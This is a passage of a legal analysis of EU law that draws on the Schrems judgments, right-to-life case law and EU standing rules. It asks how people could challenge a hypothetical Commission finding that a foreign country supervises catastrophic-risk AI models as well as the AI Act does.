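The Court of Justice looked first at Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the legal basis for PRISM. A special American court approves programmes under this section once a year. By the Commission's own account, the American court checks that a programme aims to gather foreign intelligence, but not whether the agencies have properly targeted individuals. The Court of Justice found that the section set no limits on the power it granted and offered no guarantees to foreigners whom the agencies might target.

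Executive Order 12333 allowed the intelligence agencies to obtain data in transit to the United States without judicial review. PPD-28, a presidential directive from 2014, restricted surveillance under both instruments but permitted bulk collection where the agencies could not name a specific target. In answer to a question from the Court, the American government accepted that individuals could not enforce the directive against the authorities in court. The Court concluded that neither programme was limited to what was strictly necessary.

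For remedies, the Privacy Shield relied on an ombudsperson, a senior State Department official who would handle complaints from Europeans. The Secretary of State appointed her and received her reports, and the Commission's decision did not protect her from dismissal. The American government had promised that the intelligence agencies would correct any violation she found, but the decision did not show that she could order them to do so. The Court held that the ombudsperson fell short of the independent tribunal that Article 47 requires, and declared the Privacy Shield invalid. The United States has since set up a review body whose guarantees satisfied the General Court in the Latombe case, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*.

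In Schrems II, the Court measured American law against the Charter. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so much of what European intelligence services do never faces the same test. An American official could fairly object that it is unclear what American law had to be equivalent to. For a judge, though, the Charter is a far easier standard to apply than the actual conduct of 27 countries' intelligence services.

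### The same standard for a treaty

This standard also applies to treaties. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which airlines would send Canada the booking records of everyone flying there from the EU. Canadian authorities would analyse the records automatically, before the passengers landed, to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The European Parliament, which had to approve the agreement, asked the Court of Justice whether it was lawful. The Court's press release, *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union* (2017), notes that this was the first time the Court had ruled on whether a draft treaty complied with the Charter.

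Opinion 1/15 repeats the test from Schrems I almost word for word, but derives it directly from the right to data protection, whereas Schrems I had interpreted a clause in a directive. The test therefore applied regardless of the arrangement's legal form. The Court of Justice also allowed Canada to pass the records on to another country only if that country had a comparable agreement with the EU or an adequacy decision covering the authorities concerned.

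The Court accepted the scheme in principle. Booking records can reveal a passenger's relationships, finances and state of health, but they concern only certain aspects of private life, so the agreement left the essence of the right intact. Canada could receive the records of all passengers, but once passengers had left the country, it could keep only the records of those against whom there was objective evidence, for five years. The Court also found three of the 19 categories of data too vague, one of them partly because it ended in "etc.". The agreement could not enter into force unless it was amended.

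The Court also faulted the agreement for letting Canada assign oversight to a body "created by administrative means" with a record of autonomy. Such a body might take instructions from a superior, so the Court held that the agreement did not clearly guarantee the independent supervision that Article 8 requires.

That passage bears on a current dispute over whether the United States still has the independent supervisor that EU law requires. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled, in Trump v. Slaughter, against the independence of the FTC, which still enforces companies' commitments under the present American adequacy decision. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the requirement is no longer met, and counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. European and American officials replied in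 November that the ruling does not breach the requirement, as Duball reports. Opinion 1/15 supports noyb's argument. The officials can answer that a foreign country may use different means, but they would still have to show which American institution now acts as an independent regulator.

### What a judge can check

All these cases concerned an alleged wrong that a state did, or could do, with somebody's data. The Court treats a public authority's access to personal data as an interference with the rights in Articles 7 and 8, even if the data are not sensitive and the person suffers no harm. Schrems therefore did not need to prove that the NSA had read his messages, and nobody had to estimate the chance that it would.

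Judges also knew what safeguards to look for. A surveillance law must define when the authorities may obtain data and what they may do with them. In Opinion 1/15 the Court added that a court or independent body should normally approve the use of passengers' records during their stay in Canada, and that Canada should tell passengers about such use once doing so could no longer harm an investigation. Judges can usually tell from the text of a law whether a safeguard is missing. They can also examine a remedy by finding out who appoints an ombudsperson, who can dismiss her and whether the agencies must obey her. Much of the decisive evidence in Schrems II came from the Commission's decision and the American government's answers.

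The Court was much less strict about whether the Canadian scheme worked. It accepted that analysing the records helped to protect the public, citing the Commission's statement that the analysis had led to 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year, or about one for every 157,000. The Court did not discuss what the arrests were for, or whether ordinary border checks would have caught the same people.

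Much of a challenge to the sample finding would concern this kind of effectiveness. The danger would come from a private developer's model, and X's government might be at fault only for supervising the developer badly. Article 8 of the Charter lists safeguards for personal data, but the Charter has no similar list for catastrophic AI risk. A judge could still examine the rules on the independence of X's supervisor, but would find little in the Charter for assessing the supervisor's testing.

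## Whether the right to life can supply a standard for catastrophic risk

Article 2 of the Charter is much less detailed than the article on data protection. It only gives everyone the right to life and bans the death penalty. Someone challenging the sample finding would have to persuade a court that this right obliges the Commission to check how well X controls dangerous AI models, and that it gives judges a standard to apply.

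### From the Charter to Strasbourg

Three other Charter articles could support the challenge. Article 3 protects physical and mental integrity. Article 35 gives people access to preventive health care and medical treatment, and requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies. Article 37 requires a high level of environmental protection, which would matter if, for example, an AI system helped someone sabotage a chemical plant.

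Most of the detailed law on the right to life comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty between 46 European states that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. Article 2 of each document protects the right to life. Article 7 of the Charter, the privacy article on which the Schrems judgments partly rest, corresponds to Article 8 of the Convention, which the Strasbourg court has extended to health and quality of life. The EU is not a party to the Convention, so nobody can sue the Commission in Strasbourg, but the Court of Justice must treat the Strasbourg court's interpretation of these rights as a minimum.

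The right to life most obviously forbids the state to kill. The European Court of Human Rights has also derived positive obligations from it, and the Court of Justice has begun to do the same with the Charter. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), a case about data retention, the Court of Justice accepted that Articles 3 and 7 can oblige public authorities to protect people from crimes by others.

### The duty to control dangerous activities

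One of the leading judgments on the right to life is largely about how to regulate a rubbish tip. Yet Seminara (2017) observed in *Risk Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights* that European lawyers tend to think of risk regulation as market law and overlook human rights.

On 28 April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal tip in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul. The refuse buried about ten slum houses and 39 people died, according to the environmental news site edie. Nine of the dead were relatives of a Mr Öneryıldız. Two years earlier, experts reporting to a local court had warned that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council tried to have their report set aside, and later opposed a district mayor who wanted the courts to close the site.

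In Öneryıldız v Turkey (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or private, that may endanger it, and above all to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. The court rejected Turkey's argument that it had no duty to act without an immediate danger, and that otherwise anyone living near an airport or a nuclear power station might claim a violation. The state must regulate how such activities are licensed, run, secured and supervised, with rules suited to their particular dangers, and must inform the public about the risk. If the authorities know or ought to know of a real and immediate risk to certain people, they must also take specific steps to prevent it. The court accepted that it could not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, but Istanbul could have installed a gas-extraction system without straining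 its budget.

The court found a second violation in the legal proceedings that followed. Turkish judges gave two mayors suspended fines of about €9.70 for negligence but never addressed officials' responsibility for the deaths.

The strongest argument against a lax sample finding starts from the duty to regulate. Article 55 of the AI Act and the AI Office's powers are the EU's system for controlling one dangerous activity. If the Commission exempts X's developers from that system, it must ensure that X's own system protects people in the EU about as well. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about data in Schrems I. But the Istanbul authorities had a specific warning about a specific site and a cheap, familiar way to make it safe, and the Commission would seldom have either.

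### How real and how near the danger must be

Two more recent judgments deal with dangers to much larger groups. In the *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women, with an average age of 73, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves kill older people in particular. Four women also complained individually.

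The *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) came from the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, an area of 90 municipalities and 2.9 million people around Naples and Caserta. Criminal gangs, businesses and residents had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste there for decades. The authorities knew by the early 1990s. In 1997 a former gang member described the practice to a parliamentary commission, which kept his evidence secret until 2013.

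The right to life applies to such dangers only if the risk is "real and imminent". In KlimaSeniorinnen, the court explained this as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, with some closeness in place and time. It did not specify a probability. The court was willing to consider the irreversibility of climate change when applying the test, but thought it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings had sufficiently life-threatening consequences. It left that question open and decided the case under Article 8 of the Convention. It found a violation by 16 votes to 1, as JURIST reported in *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024).

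In Cannavacciuolo, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life in a pollution case for the first time, according to *Putting Out Fires* (2025), by the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building. The risk was imminent because the applicants had lived for years in municipalities that the government listed as polluted. Italy objected that nobody had proved a link between the waste and any applicant's illness. The court answered that investigating the risk was among the state's most important duties, so Italy could not rely on its own failure to investigate.

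This reasoning would help a challenger considerably. If X's supervisor has never tested whether a model can help to design a pathogen, the Commission could not defend its finding by pointing out that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. But the uncertainty in Italy was narrower. Both sides accepted that dioxins and heavy metals endanger health, but disagreed about whether the waste had made particular people ill. With AI, experts disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen at all.

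### Who counts as a victim

The Strasbourg court hears only victims and, in some cases, their representatives, not people suing simply in the public interest. Öneryıldız qualified easily because members of his family had died. For climate change, an individual must show a high intensity of exposure to its effects and a pressing need for personal protection, a threshold the court called "especially high". None of the four Swiss women met it. Heatwaves had affected their lives, and one had asthma, although she had never seen a doctor about the heat. The court thought that they could reasonably adapt.

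The association succeeded because it was recognised under Swiss law, existed to defend people against climate change, and genuinely represented those at risk. It did not have to show that any of its members would have qualified as a victim. Sefkow-Werner, of the University of Zurich, contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for associations.

In Cannavacciuolo, by contrast, residents of the listed municipalities could complain but the associations could not, because the court confined the KlimaSeniorinnen criteria to climate change.

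Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might lack standing under both judgments, because she is no more exposed than her neighbours and no government has drawn up a list of threatened municipalities. An association could argue that catastrophic AI risk resembles climate change, since it too threatens everybody and may be irreversible. But the court has refused to extend the climate exception to toxic waste affecting millions of people. The judgments would not settle a challenge in Luxembourg, because the EU courts have their own standing rules, but they do show that people can share a right that none of them can enforce.

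### What the states had to do

Even if a victim gets to court, the duty to protect life may leave the government a wide choice of means. But in KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights gave states little latitude over whether to commit to combating climate change and what targets to set, and much more over how to meet those targets. A state should have a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, a carbon budget or something equivalent, and interim targets. It must also keep the targets up to date and show that it is meeting them. The court judges a state's efforts as a whole, so one defect need not amount to a violation. Switzerland's had several defects, including no quantified limit on national emissions.

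Italy had to locate the pollution and assess its severity, study its effects on health, stop the dumping and tell residents about the risks they faced. It had done some of this, but late and piecemeal. By 2019 only seven municipalities had set up the registers of contaminated areas that a 2013 regional law required, and the region had finished cleaning up 3 per cent of the sites in its wider decontamination programme. The court told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy and set up an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform, according to its summary in *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025).

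A judge reviewing the sample finding could similarly ask the Commission whether X has binding rules for the most dangerous models, and whether its supervisor investigates the risks, enforces the rules and acts in time. A country that relied entirely on developers' promises would probably fail, and so might one that never enforced its rules.

The right to life is much less help in deciding how much protection is enough. Suppose X used California's computing threshold, which is higher than the EU's. A judge could not determine from the three Strasbourg judgments whether the gap matters. For climate change, the court could draw on the Paris Agreement and the findings of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. No treaty limits catastrophic AI risk in a comparable way. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for global safeguards and independent checks, as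 Katanich (2026) reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. He also asked the countries that host AI development to agree on what the technology must never do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). If they did, judges would have a firmer standard for assessing X.

Another mismatch is that the right to life sets a minimum for everyone, whereas an equivalence test compares X with the EU. The article *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an Existential Threat* describes the AI Act as the lowest common denominator of what the member states wanted, and often unenforceable. X could match EU protection and still fall short of the minimum if EU protection were below it, or meet the minimum without being equivalent if EU protection were well above it. A challenger would therefore do best to use the right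 to interpret "equivalent" in the statute, as the Court of Justice did with "adequate", rather than as a freestanding test.

### Health and environment as principles

Articles 35 and 37 may not give anyone a right, although they look suited to this purpose. Article 52(5) distinguishes rights from principles, which the EU can implement through legislation and other acts. Judges may use a principle only to interpret those acts and rule on their legality. The official explanations to the Charter give Article 37 as an example of a principle. The sentence on health protection in Article 35 is probably one too, since it concerns EU policies and not individuals. In Glatzel (2014), the Court of Justice held that the Charter's article on integrating people with disabilities did not by itself give individuals a right they could invoke.

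A principle can nevertheless strengthen a statute. Residents living near the Ilva steelworks in Taranto sued over emissions they believed were damaging their health, as Agence Europe reported in *Ilva steelworks must close down if emissions present serious danger to environment*. A court in Milan asked the Court of Justice to interpret the EU directive on industrial emissions. In *CJEU C-626/22 / Judgment* (2024), the Court of Justice read the directive in the light of Articles 35 and 37. It held that the authorities must assess a plant's effects on human health whenever they grant or reconsider its permit, but left the Milan court to decide how dangerous Ilva was, as the press release *The operation of the Ilva steelworks must be suspended if it poses* (2024) explains. The authorities must consider every harmful substance the plant is liable to emit, including any that the first permit overlooked.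 If the plant posed serious dangers, Italy could not keep extending the operator's deadline for complying with its permit, and the plant had to stop operating.

Only the first of these rulings cites the Charter. The duty to stop a dangerous plant came from the directive itself, and Articles 35 and 37 probably could not have closed a steelworks without it. The legislature could write a similar clause into the law behind the sample finding, so that recognition would lapse if X's supervision proved seriously deficient. The AI Act's stated aim of a high level of protection for health and safety would already give a court reason to read the rest of that law with Article 35 in mind.

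### A danger without precedent

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might end humanity. They accept that nobody knows how likely that outcome is. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In their view, the size of the potential harm creates a duty to act before the science is settled.

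They cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights. Its 2019 commentary on the right to life extends the state's duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and accepts that a state can breach that duty even if nobody dies. They also cite Daniel Billy v Australia, where the committee considered danger from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. That case is weaker support than it looks, since the committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

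An older Strasbourg case, Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland (1997), is more discouraging. People living near a nuclear power station contested the renewal of its licence and lost because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger to themselves. The case concerned their access to a court, not the right to life, and the Strasbourg court has since become more receptive to uncertain risks. But a reactor accident is probably the closest thing in its case law to a rare technological catastrophe. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that none of the court's key technology judgments concerned AI as such, so they offer little further guidance.

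The opponents Druzin and colleagues answer mostly object to precautionary regulation, not to their reading of the right to life. The legal scholar John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because AI's benefits are certain, the danger is disputed and regulators will know more later. Castro and McLaughlin argue that precaution slows innovation and economic growth. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability.

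McGinnis's point about benefits could also be made as an argument about rights. AI that finds new medicines protects life, and patients might die while the Commission delayed recognising X. No court is well placed to weigh those deaths against a disputed chance of a much larger disaster. Judges are therefore unlikely to read the right to life as requiring a particular model to be prohibited or restricted on these grounds alone. A duty to investigate is easier to defend, because it applies whichever side is correct about the probability. A court could annul a finding that the Commission made without asking whether X tests for dangerous capabilities, and could do so without deciding how dangerous the models are.

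### A private developer in another country

The Commission could also argue that the danger comes from a private company in a country it does not govern. The company's private status makes little difference, because the duty in Öneryıldız covers private activities, and many of those who polluted the Terra dei Fuochi were criminals operating outside any regulation.

The location is a more serious difficulty, since the Convention normally protects only people within a state's jurisdiction. On the day it decided KlimaSeniorinnen, the Strasbourg court dismissed Duarte Agostinho, in which young people in Portugal had tried to hold other European countries responsible for climate change. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, under which a state can be responsible for serious harm abroad caused by activities on its territory. That opinion would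 help mainly in a case against X.

A challenger to the sample finding does not need to extend the Convention in this way, because the people she wants to protect live in the EU, X's developer offers its model there, and the finding is an act of the EU. Her complaint is that the Commission has removed a safeguard within the EU.

The complaint is strongest where somebody in Europe could misuse the model, and weaker where a developer could lose control of a system in its own laboratory in X. If the developer never offered that system in the EU, Article 55 would not have applied to it, so the finding would have removed no protection. The Commission could not dismiss the whole complaint merely because the EU controls a small part of the global risk, since the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment requires each state to do its part, but the challenger would still have to show that the EU had a part in reducing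 that risk.

### A remedy before the harm

If a company misuses someone's medical records, she can have them deleted and claim damages, which remedies at least part of the harm. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody to compensate and no court to order compensation. Even a smaller disaster could cost more than most developers can pay, since €1 million for each of 100,000 deaths comes to €100 billion. The prosecutions that Öneryıldız requires might deter a careless developer, but they cannot help those who have died. For harm of this kind, the effective remedy that Article 47 of the Charter guarantees has to be available before the harm occurs.

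Annulling a flawed equivalence finding would protect life only if the judgment came before the disaster. The General Court took two years to decide the Latombe case, and developers can release several generations of models in that time. EU judges can suspend an act while a case is pending, but the applicant must show a sufficient probability that she would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage. A catastrophe would be irreparable, but its likelihood is disputed, so the application would probably fail.

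A judgment also takes time to have any effect. More than a year after KlimaSeniorinnen, the committee of governments that supervises Strasbourg judgments still found Switzerland's response insufficient and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

The legislature could do more than the courts by including the remedy in the finding itself. It could keep the AI Office's power to stop a dangerous model and delay recognition until the Commission had published its assessment of X and given opponents time to sue. The Strasbourg cases support publication in particular, because they require states to give people access to the studies they need to judge a risk to themselves. The Commission would have to withhold some test results, such as those that would help someone make a weapon, but an independent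 body could examine them. If the Commission withheld the whole assessment, people in the EU might learn of a weakness in X's supervision only after an accident.

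## Access to court: who can challenge a finding

Opponents of a finding can argue in a national court that it is invalid, and that court can refer the question to the Court of Justice. They can also sue the Commission directly in the General Court. Data protection law lets almost anyone whose data might leave the EU take the national route. The AI Act has no comparable provision for the most capable models, and the EU courts have repeatedly refused to hear direct claims from people who face the same danger as everyone else.

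### From a complaint to the Court of Justice

Schrems did not formally contest the Commission's Safe Harbour decision, even in the Irish High Court, but that court thought his case depended on it. In July 2014 it asked the Court of Justice whether the decision prevented the Irish data protection authority from investigating his complaint about Facebook.

The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that an adequacy decision binds every authority in the member states until the Court itself declares it invalid. A data protection authority therefore cannot rule that American protection is inadequate. But the Charter gives people a right to bring claims to such an authority, and a Commission decision cannot remove that right. The authority must examine the complaint "with all due diligence", even when it in effect challenges the decision. Anyone whose data has been or could be transferred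 may complain. The Irish authority has no power over what happens in America, but it can check transfers out of Ireland because sending the data is itself a use of data in Ireland.

If the authority rejects the complaint, the complainant must be able to contest the rejection in a national court. If the authority agrees with the complaint, national law must allow it to go to court itself. A national court that finds the objections to the adequacy decision well founded must refer the question to the Court of Justice, because only that court can declare an EU act invalid. Schrems I followed a rejection by the Irish authority, while Schrems II began when the authority shared Schrems's doubts about a later version of his complaint and brought proceedings against Facebook and Schrems in the High Court in 2016.

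The GDPR now contains most of this route. Article 77 lets people complain to a data protection authority, for example in the country where they live or work. Article 78 lets them challenge the authority's decision in court, or take the authority to court if it has told them nothing about their complaint for three months. Article 79 lets them sue the company that uses their data directly. Article 80 lets a non-profit organisation exercise these rights for them, and member states may allow such organisations to act without any individual's mandate.

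Article 80 matters because few people would pursue a case like Schrems's alone. In August 2020, a month after Schrems II, noyb filed 101 complaints about websites that were still sending visitors' data to Google or Facebook in the United States. An organisation that regularly brings cases can choose a good complainant and a receptive authority for each one, and can continue after losing some.

The route has no deadline either, so Schrems could complain almost thirteen years after the Commission adopted Safe Harbour. But the route is slow, and the complainant does not control it. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* points out that she cannot force a national court to refer a question, and that the court decides how to word it.

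### Suing the Commission directly

Under Article 263 TFEU, a person or company has two months to ask the General Court to annul an EU act. Advocates General advise the Court of Justice before it rules, and one such opinion, *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 12 June 2025* (Emiliou, 2025), lists three kinds of act that an applicant can challenge: an act addressed to them, an act of direct and individual concern to them, and a "regulatory act" that is of direct concern to them and needs no implementing measures. A regulatory act is a general measure that is not legislation.

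The strict reading of individual concern dates from 1963. Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany reduce the import duty on the fruit. The Court of Justice held that an act concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of "attributes which are peculiar to them" or circumstances that set them apart from all other persons, as if the act were addressed to them. Plaumann did not meet this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

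The exception for regulatory acts came with the Lisbon Treaty in 2009. Burelli (2026), in *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*, analyses two cases that show how much easier it is to meet than the test of individual concern. The EU's energy agency had capped prices on the platforms for grid-balancing electricity at €15,000 per megawatt-hour for 48 months, down from a technical limit of about €99,999. In June 2025 the General Court held that the cap did not individually concern two suppliers, RWE and Uniper, because it affected every supplier in the same way. But it was a regulatory act that concerned them directly, so they could have contested it without showing anything more. They had gone to the agency's own appeal board instead, and by the time they asked the General Court to annul the cap itself, the deadline had passed.

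The sample finding would probably also be a regulatory act, because it would be a general measure adopted by the Commission. It would free X's developers from their EU duties without any further step by a national authority. An applicant might therefore need to show only direct concern, meaning that the act changes her legal position and that nobody else can choose whether it does.

That would still exclude most people. The cap limited what RWE could charge. The sample finding would change the legal position of X's developers, but a woman in Lyon who fears their models would have the same rights and duties as before. She could reply that the finding takes away a protection that Article 55 of the AI Act had given her, but this would work only if a court read Article 55 as protecting her personally and not just the public. Someone contesting an adequacy decision can at least point to transfers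 of his own data, as Latombe did in his direct action. A rights basis could therefore help with access as well as the standard, provided the legislature wrote the safety duties as owed to individuals.

### When everyone is at risk

When an applicant must show individual concern, sharing a danger with others counts against her. In Carvalho, ten families from the EU, Kenya and Fiji, together with an association of Sámi people in Sweden, asked the EU courts to annul three EU climate acts from 2018. They argued that the acts allowed too many emissions and violated their fundamental rights. Some applicants were farmers who had suffered from drought, and others had lost income to floods, heatwaves or melting snow. The acts were legislation, so the exception for regulatory acts did not apply.

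The families argued that climate change affected each of them differently. The Court of Justice accepted in 2021 that it might, but held that such differences did not distinguish them in the way the Plaumann test requires. It also rejected the argument that alleging a violation of a fundamental right is enough for individual concern, because almost anyone can allege one and the condition would become meaningless. The association also failed to establish standing. An association can sue if a law gives it procedural rights, if its members could sue themselves, or if the act affects its own interests, such as its role as a negotiator.

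Winter (2023), in *Plaumann Withering*, objects that legal protection shrinks under this test as the harm becomes more serious and widespread. He represented the Carvalho families, so he is not neutral, but he gives good examples. In one case the Court heard photocopier exporters after an EU anti-dumping measure had been set to cut their profit margin from an estimated 14.6 per cent to 5 per cent. It would not hear the Carvalho farmers, who said that their land was becoming impossible to cultivate.

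The closest parallel to catastrophic AI risk is a case from 1995. Ms Danielsson, a resident of Tahiti, asked for an urgent order requiring the Commission to prohibit a French nuclear test whose fallout, she said, would reach her island. The president of what is now the General Court accepted that she might suffer personal damage, but refused the order because anybody living in the area could suffer the same damage.

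Carvalho also shows that relying on a fundamental right does not by itself give a challenger access to a court. The families relied on Charter rights but never got a hearing on them. Schrems also relied on Charter rights, but legislation had given him an authority to complain to and a national court to appeal to. Even if the right to life applied in full to the sample finding, a challenger would still need a similar route to court.

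### Medicines

Decisions about medicines are closer to the sample finding than climate legislation is, because the Commission decides whether a particular product is safe enough for the EU market. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups of individuals asked the General Court to annul the Commission's vaccine authorisations. The court dismissed all these actions for lack of direct and individual concern, according to Altius' *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* (2026). No judge in these proceedings examined whether the applicants' fears were justified.

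People who wanted a product on the market brought the case that gives the note its title. Translarna is a medicine for some young patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The Commission granted it a conditional authorisation in 2014 and renewed it every year until 2024, when the EU's expert committee on medicines twice advised against renewal. On 28 March 2025, the Commission refused to renew it. The next day, mothers of children with the disease founded an association in Parma, which then sued. The General Court ruled that the association met none of the conditions under which associations can sue. The association pointed out that the court had let a patient group join another company's case as an intervener. The court replied that an interest in the outcome is enough to support someone else's action but not to bring one.

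Companies have much better access to court. Makers of generic drugs have contested an extra year of market protection for Tecfidera, Biogen's multiple sclerosis medicine, and Biogen has contested the authorisation of generic rivals. Altius concludes that businesses with a concrete economic stake can generally get a hearing, while those who represent wider interests mostly cannot. Competitors' lawsuits can expose a badly reasoned decision and occasionally serve patients too, but a company brings them only when a stricter decision would be profitable.

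### The test after Nicoventures

In 2025 the Court of Justice had an opportunity to relax the Plaumann test. In June 2022 the Commission had withdrawn an exemption for flavoured heated tobacco. Nicoventures and five other companies in the British American Tobacco group sold such products and challenged the withdrawal. The General Court held in 2023 that the measure concerned them directly but not individually, and the companies appealed.

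Emiliou advised the Court to keep the basic idea of the Plaumann test but apply it more realistically. According to *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*, he wanted a single judgment to put the case law in order. He also proposed that people could belong to a specially affected group even if others might join it later, and that courts should treat non-profit bodies like companies and non-economic interests like economic ones. The last proposal would have mattered most for a challenge to the sample finding.

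The Court did not take it up. It set aside the General Court's ruling and allowed the companies to sue, but only because the measure affected rights they already had. Under its test, applicants must be identifiable when the EU adopts the act, and specific characteristics must distinguish them from others to whom it applies. The companies' permissions to sell the products did not have to be exclusive. Burelli sees the judgment as a sign of greater flexibility, whereas *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* calls the change "rather tame". Burelli seems right about companies, but nothing has changed for people worried about a shared risk.

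The companies had in any case already been heard, because they had also contested the Irish rules that put the measure into effect. The Irish High Court referred the question of the measure's validity to the Court of Justice, which upheld it in June 2025 (Tobacco Control Laws, *PJ Carroll and Nicoventures Trading v. Minister of Health*). The EU courts often defend the Plaumann test by arguing that national courts can fill the gaps it leaves. That argument works when there are national rules to contest, but the Carvalho families could hardly have found a national dispute that depended on whether the EU's climate targets were too weak, because member states are free to set stricter ones.

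Later cases give little reason to expect a looser test. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 15 January 2026* (2026), an association of Spanish mail delivery firms failed to get a hearing on state aid for the postal service. The General Court has also refused to ease access for associations in line with KlimaSeniorinnen, reasoning that the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights and that Charter rights cannot override conditions in the treaty. The association in that case, which concerned the rule of law, has appealed. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to delete the requirement of individual concern from Article 263, but every member state would have to agree.

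Under Nicoventures, X's developers would have a good claim to be heard if the Commission withdrew the sample finding, because they would lose an exemption they already had and the Commission would know exactly who they were. If the Commission kept the finding after X's supervision had collapsed, the people in danger would have a very weak claim. The law on access would therefore put more pressure on the Commission to keep a finding than to end it.

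### An exception for environmental organisations

The legislature can correct this imbalance without changing the treaties, and it has done so for the environment. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty to which the EU belongs, requires its parties to let members of the public challenge official acts that break environmental law. The convention's monitoring committee found the Plaumann test too strict to comply with the convention. The EU addresses this through the Aarhus Regulation, which it adopted in 2006 and widened in 2021.

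The regulation avoids the Plaumann test by letting an environmental organisation challenge the Commission's refusal to change a decision, rather than the decision itself. If the Commission approves a pesticide, for example, the organisation has eight weeks to request a review and must give reasons why the approval breaks environmental law. The Commission must reply in writing, normally within 16 weeks. If it refuses to change anything, the organisation can ask the General Court to annul the refusal. The organisation does not have to show individual concern, because the refusal is addressed to it.

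The organisation does not have to show that its own rights are at stake. It must be an independent non-profit body that is more than two years old, has environmental protection as its main aim and works on the subject of its request. Since 2023, other members of the public can also ask for a review. They must either show that the act infringes their rights and affects them more directly than the general public, or gather the support of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states, with at least 250 from each. The second option is remarkable because the legal system otherwise refuses applicants when too many people are affected in the same way.

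Even a successful request can take years to have any effect. In 2018 the European Investment Bank approved a loan for a power station in Galicia that would burn forest waste. The environmental law group ClientEarth asked the bank to review its decision, but the bank refused to consider the request. The General Court annulled the refusal in January 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in July 2023, more than five years after the approval. The rulings gave ClientEarth the right to have its objections examined but did not cancel the loan.

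The organisation also has to present facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise serious doubts about the Commission's assessment, as the Court of Justice held in a 2019 judgment on genetically modified soya. An organisation can often meet this standard for a pesticide with published studies, but much of the evidence on the sample finding would be in X's confidential test results.

The regulation probably does not cover the sample finding. It applies to acts that may break environmental law, which it defines by aims that include protecting human health. An organisation could cite that definition together with the AI Act's stated purposes, which include environmental protection, but it would be hard to argue that rules on testing models for cyberattacks are environmental law. Copying the procedure into the law that authorises the finding would be more reliable than depending on a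 broad interpretation of the regulation.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act creates a right to complain, as Article 77 of the GDPR does, but a weaker one. Anyone with reason to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually the national body that polices products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not give the complainant a right to a decision, or to go to court if the authority does nothing. National law may sometimes provide these rights.

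A member of the public has even less recourse over the most capable models. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. Article 89 gives a right to complain about these developers only to "downstream providers", which are firms that build someone else's model into their own AI systems. Article 90 also allows a panel of independent scientists to alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. A member of the public can write to the Office or to a scientist on the panel, but neither has to give her an answer that she could challenge in court.

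A complaint about a chatbot may have slightly better prospects, because the AI Office is also the market surveillance authority for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. An Article 85 complaint about such a system can therefore reach the Office, but it would concern the duties that apply to the system, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. The duties to test the underlying model for catastrophic risks are in Article 55, and Article 85 provides no way to bring a complaint about those duties to the people who enforce them.

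The choice of supervisor therefore matters as much as the wording of the complaint right. Schrems's case could reach the Court of Justice because an Irish authority had made a decision that an Irish court could review. If the supervisor is an EU body, there is no national decision to review and no obvious occasion for a preliminary reference. Anyone who wanted to force the Commission to act would have to sue it in the General Court for inaction, and would face much the same requirements of direct and individual concern.

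Consumer law may offer a route to court. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions. The directive lets approved organisations ask a national court to stop a company's infringement if it harms or may harm consumers collectively. They don't need a mandate from individual consumers or proof that anyone has suffered a loss. Austria and Ireland approved noyb as such an organisation in 2024.

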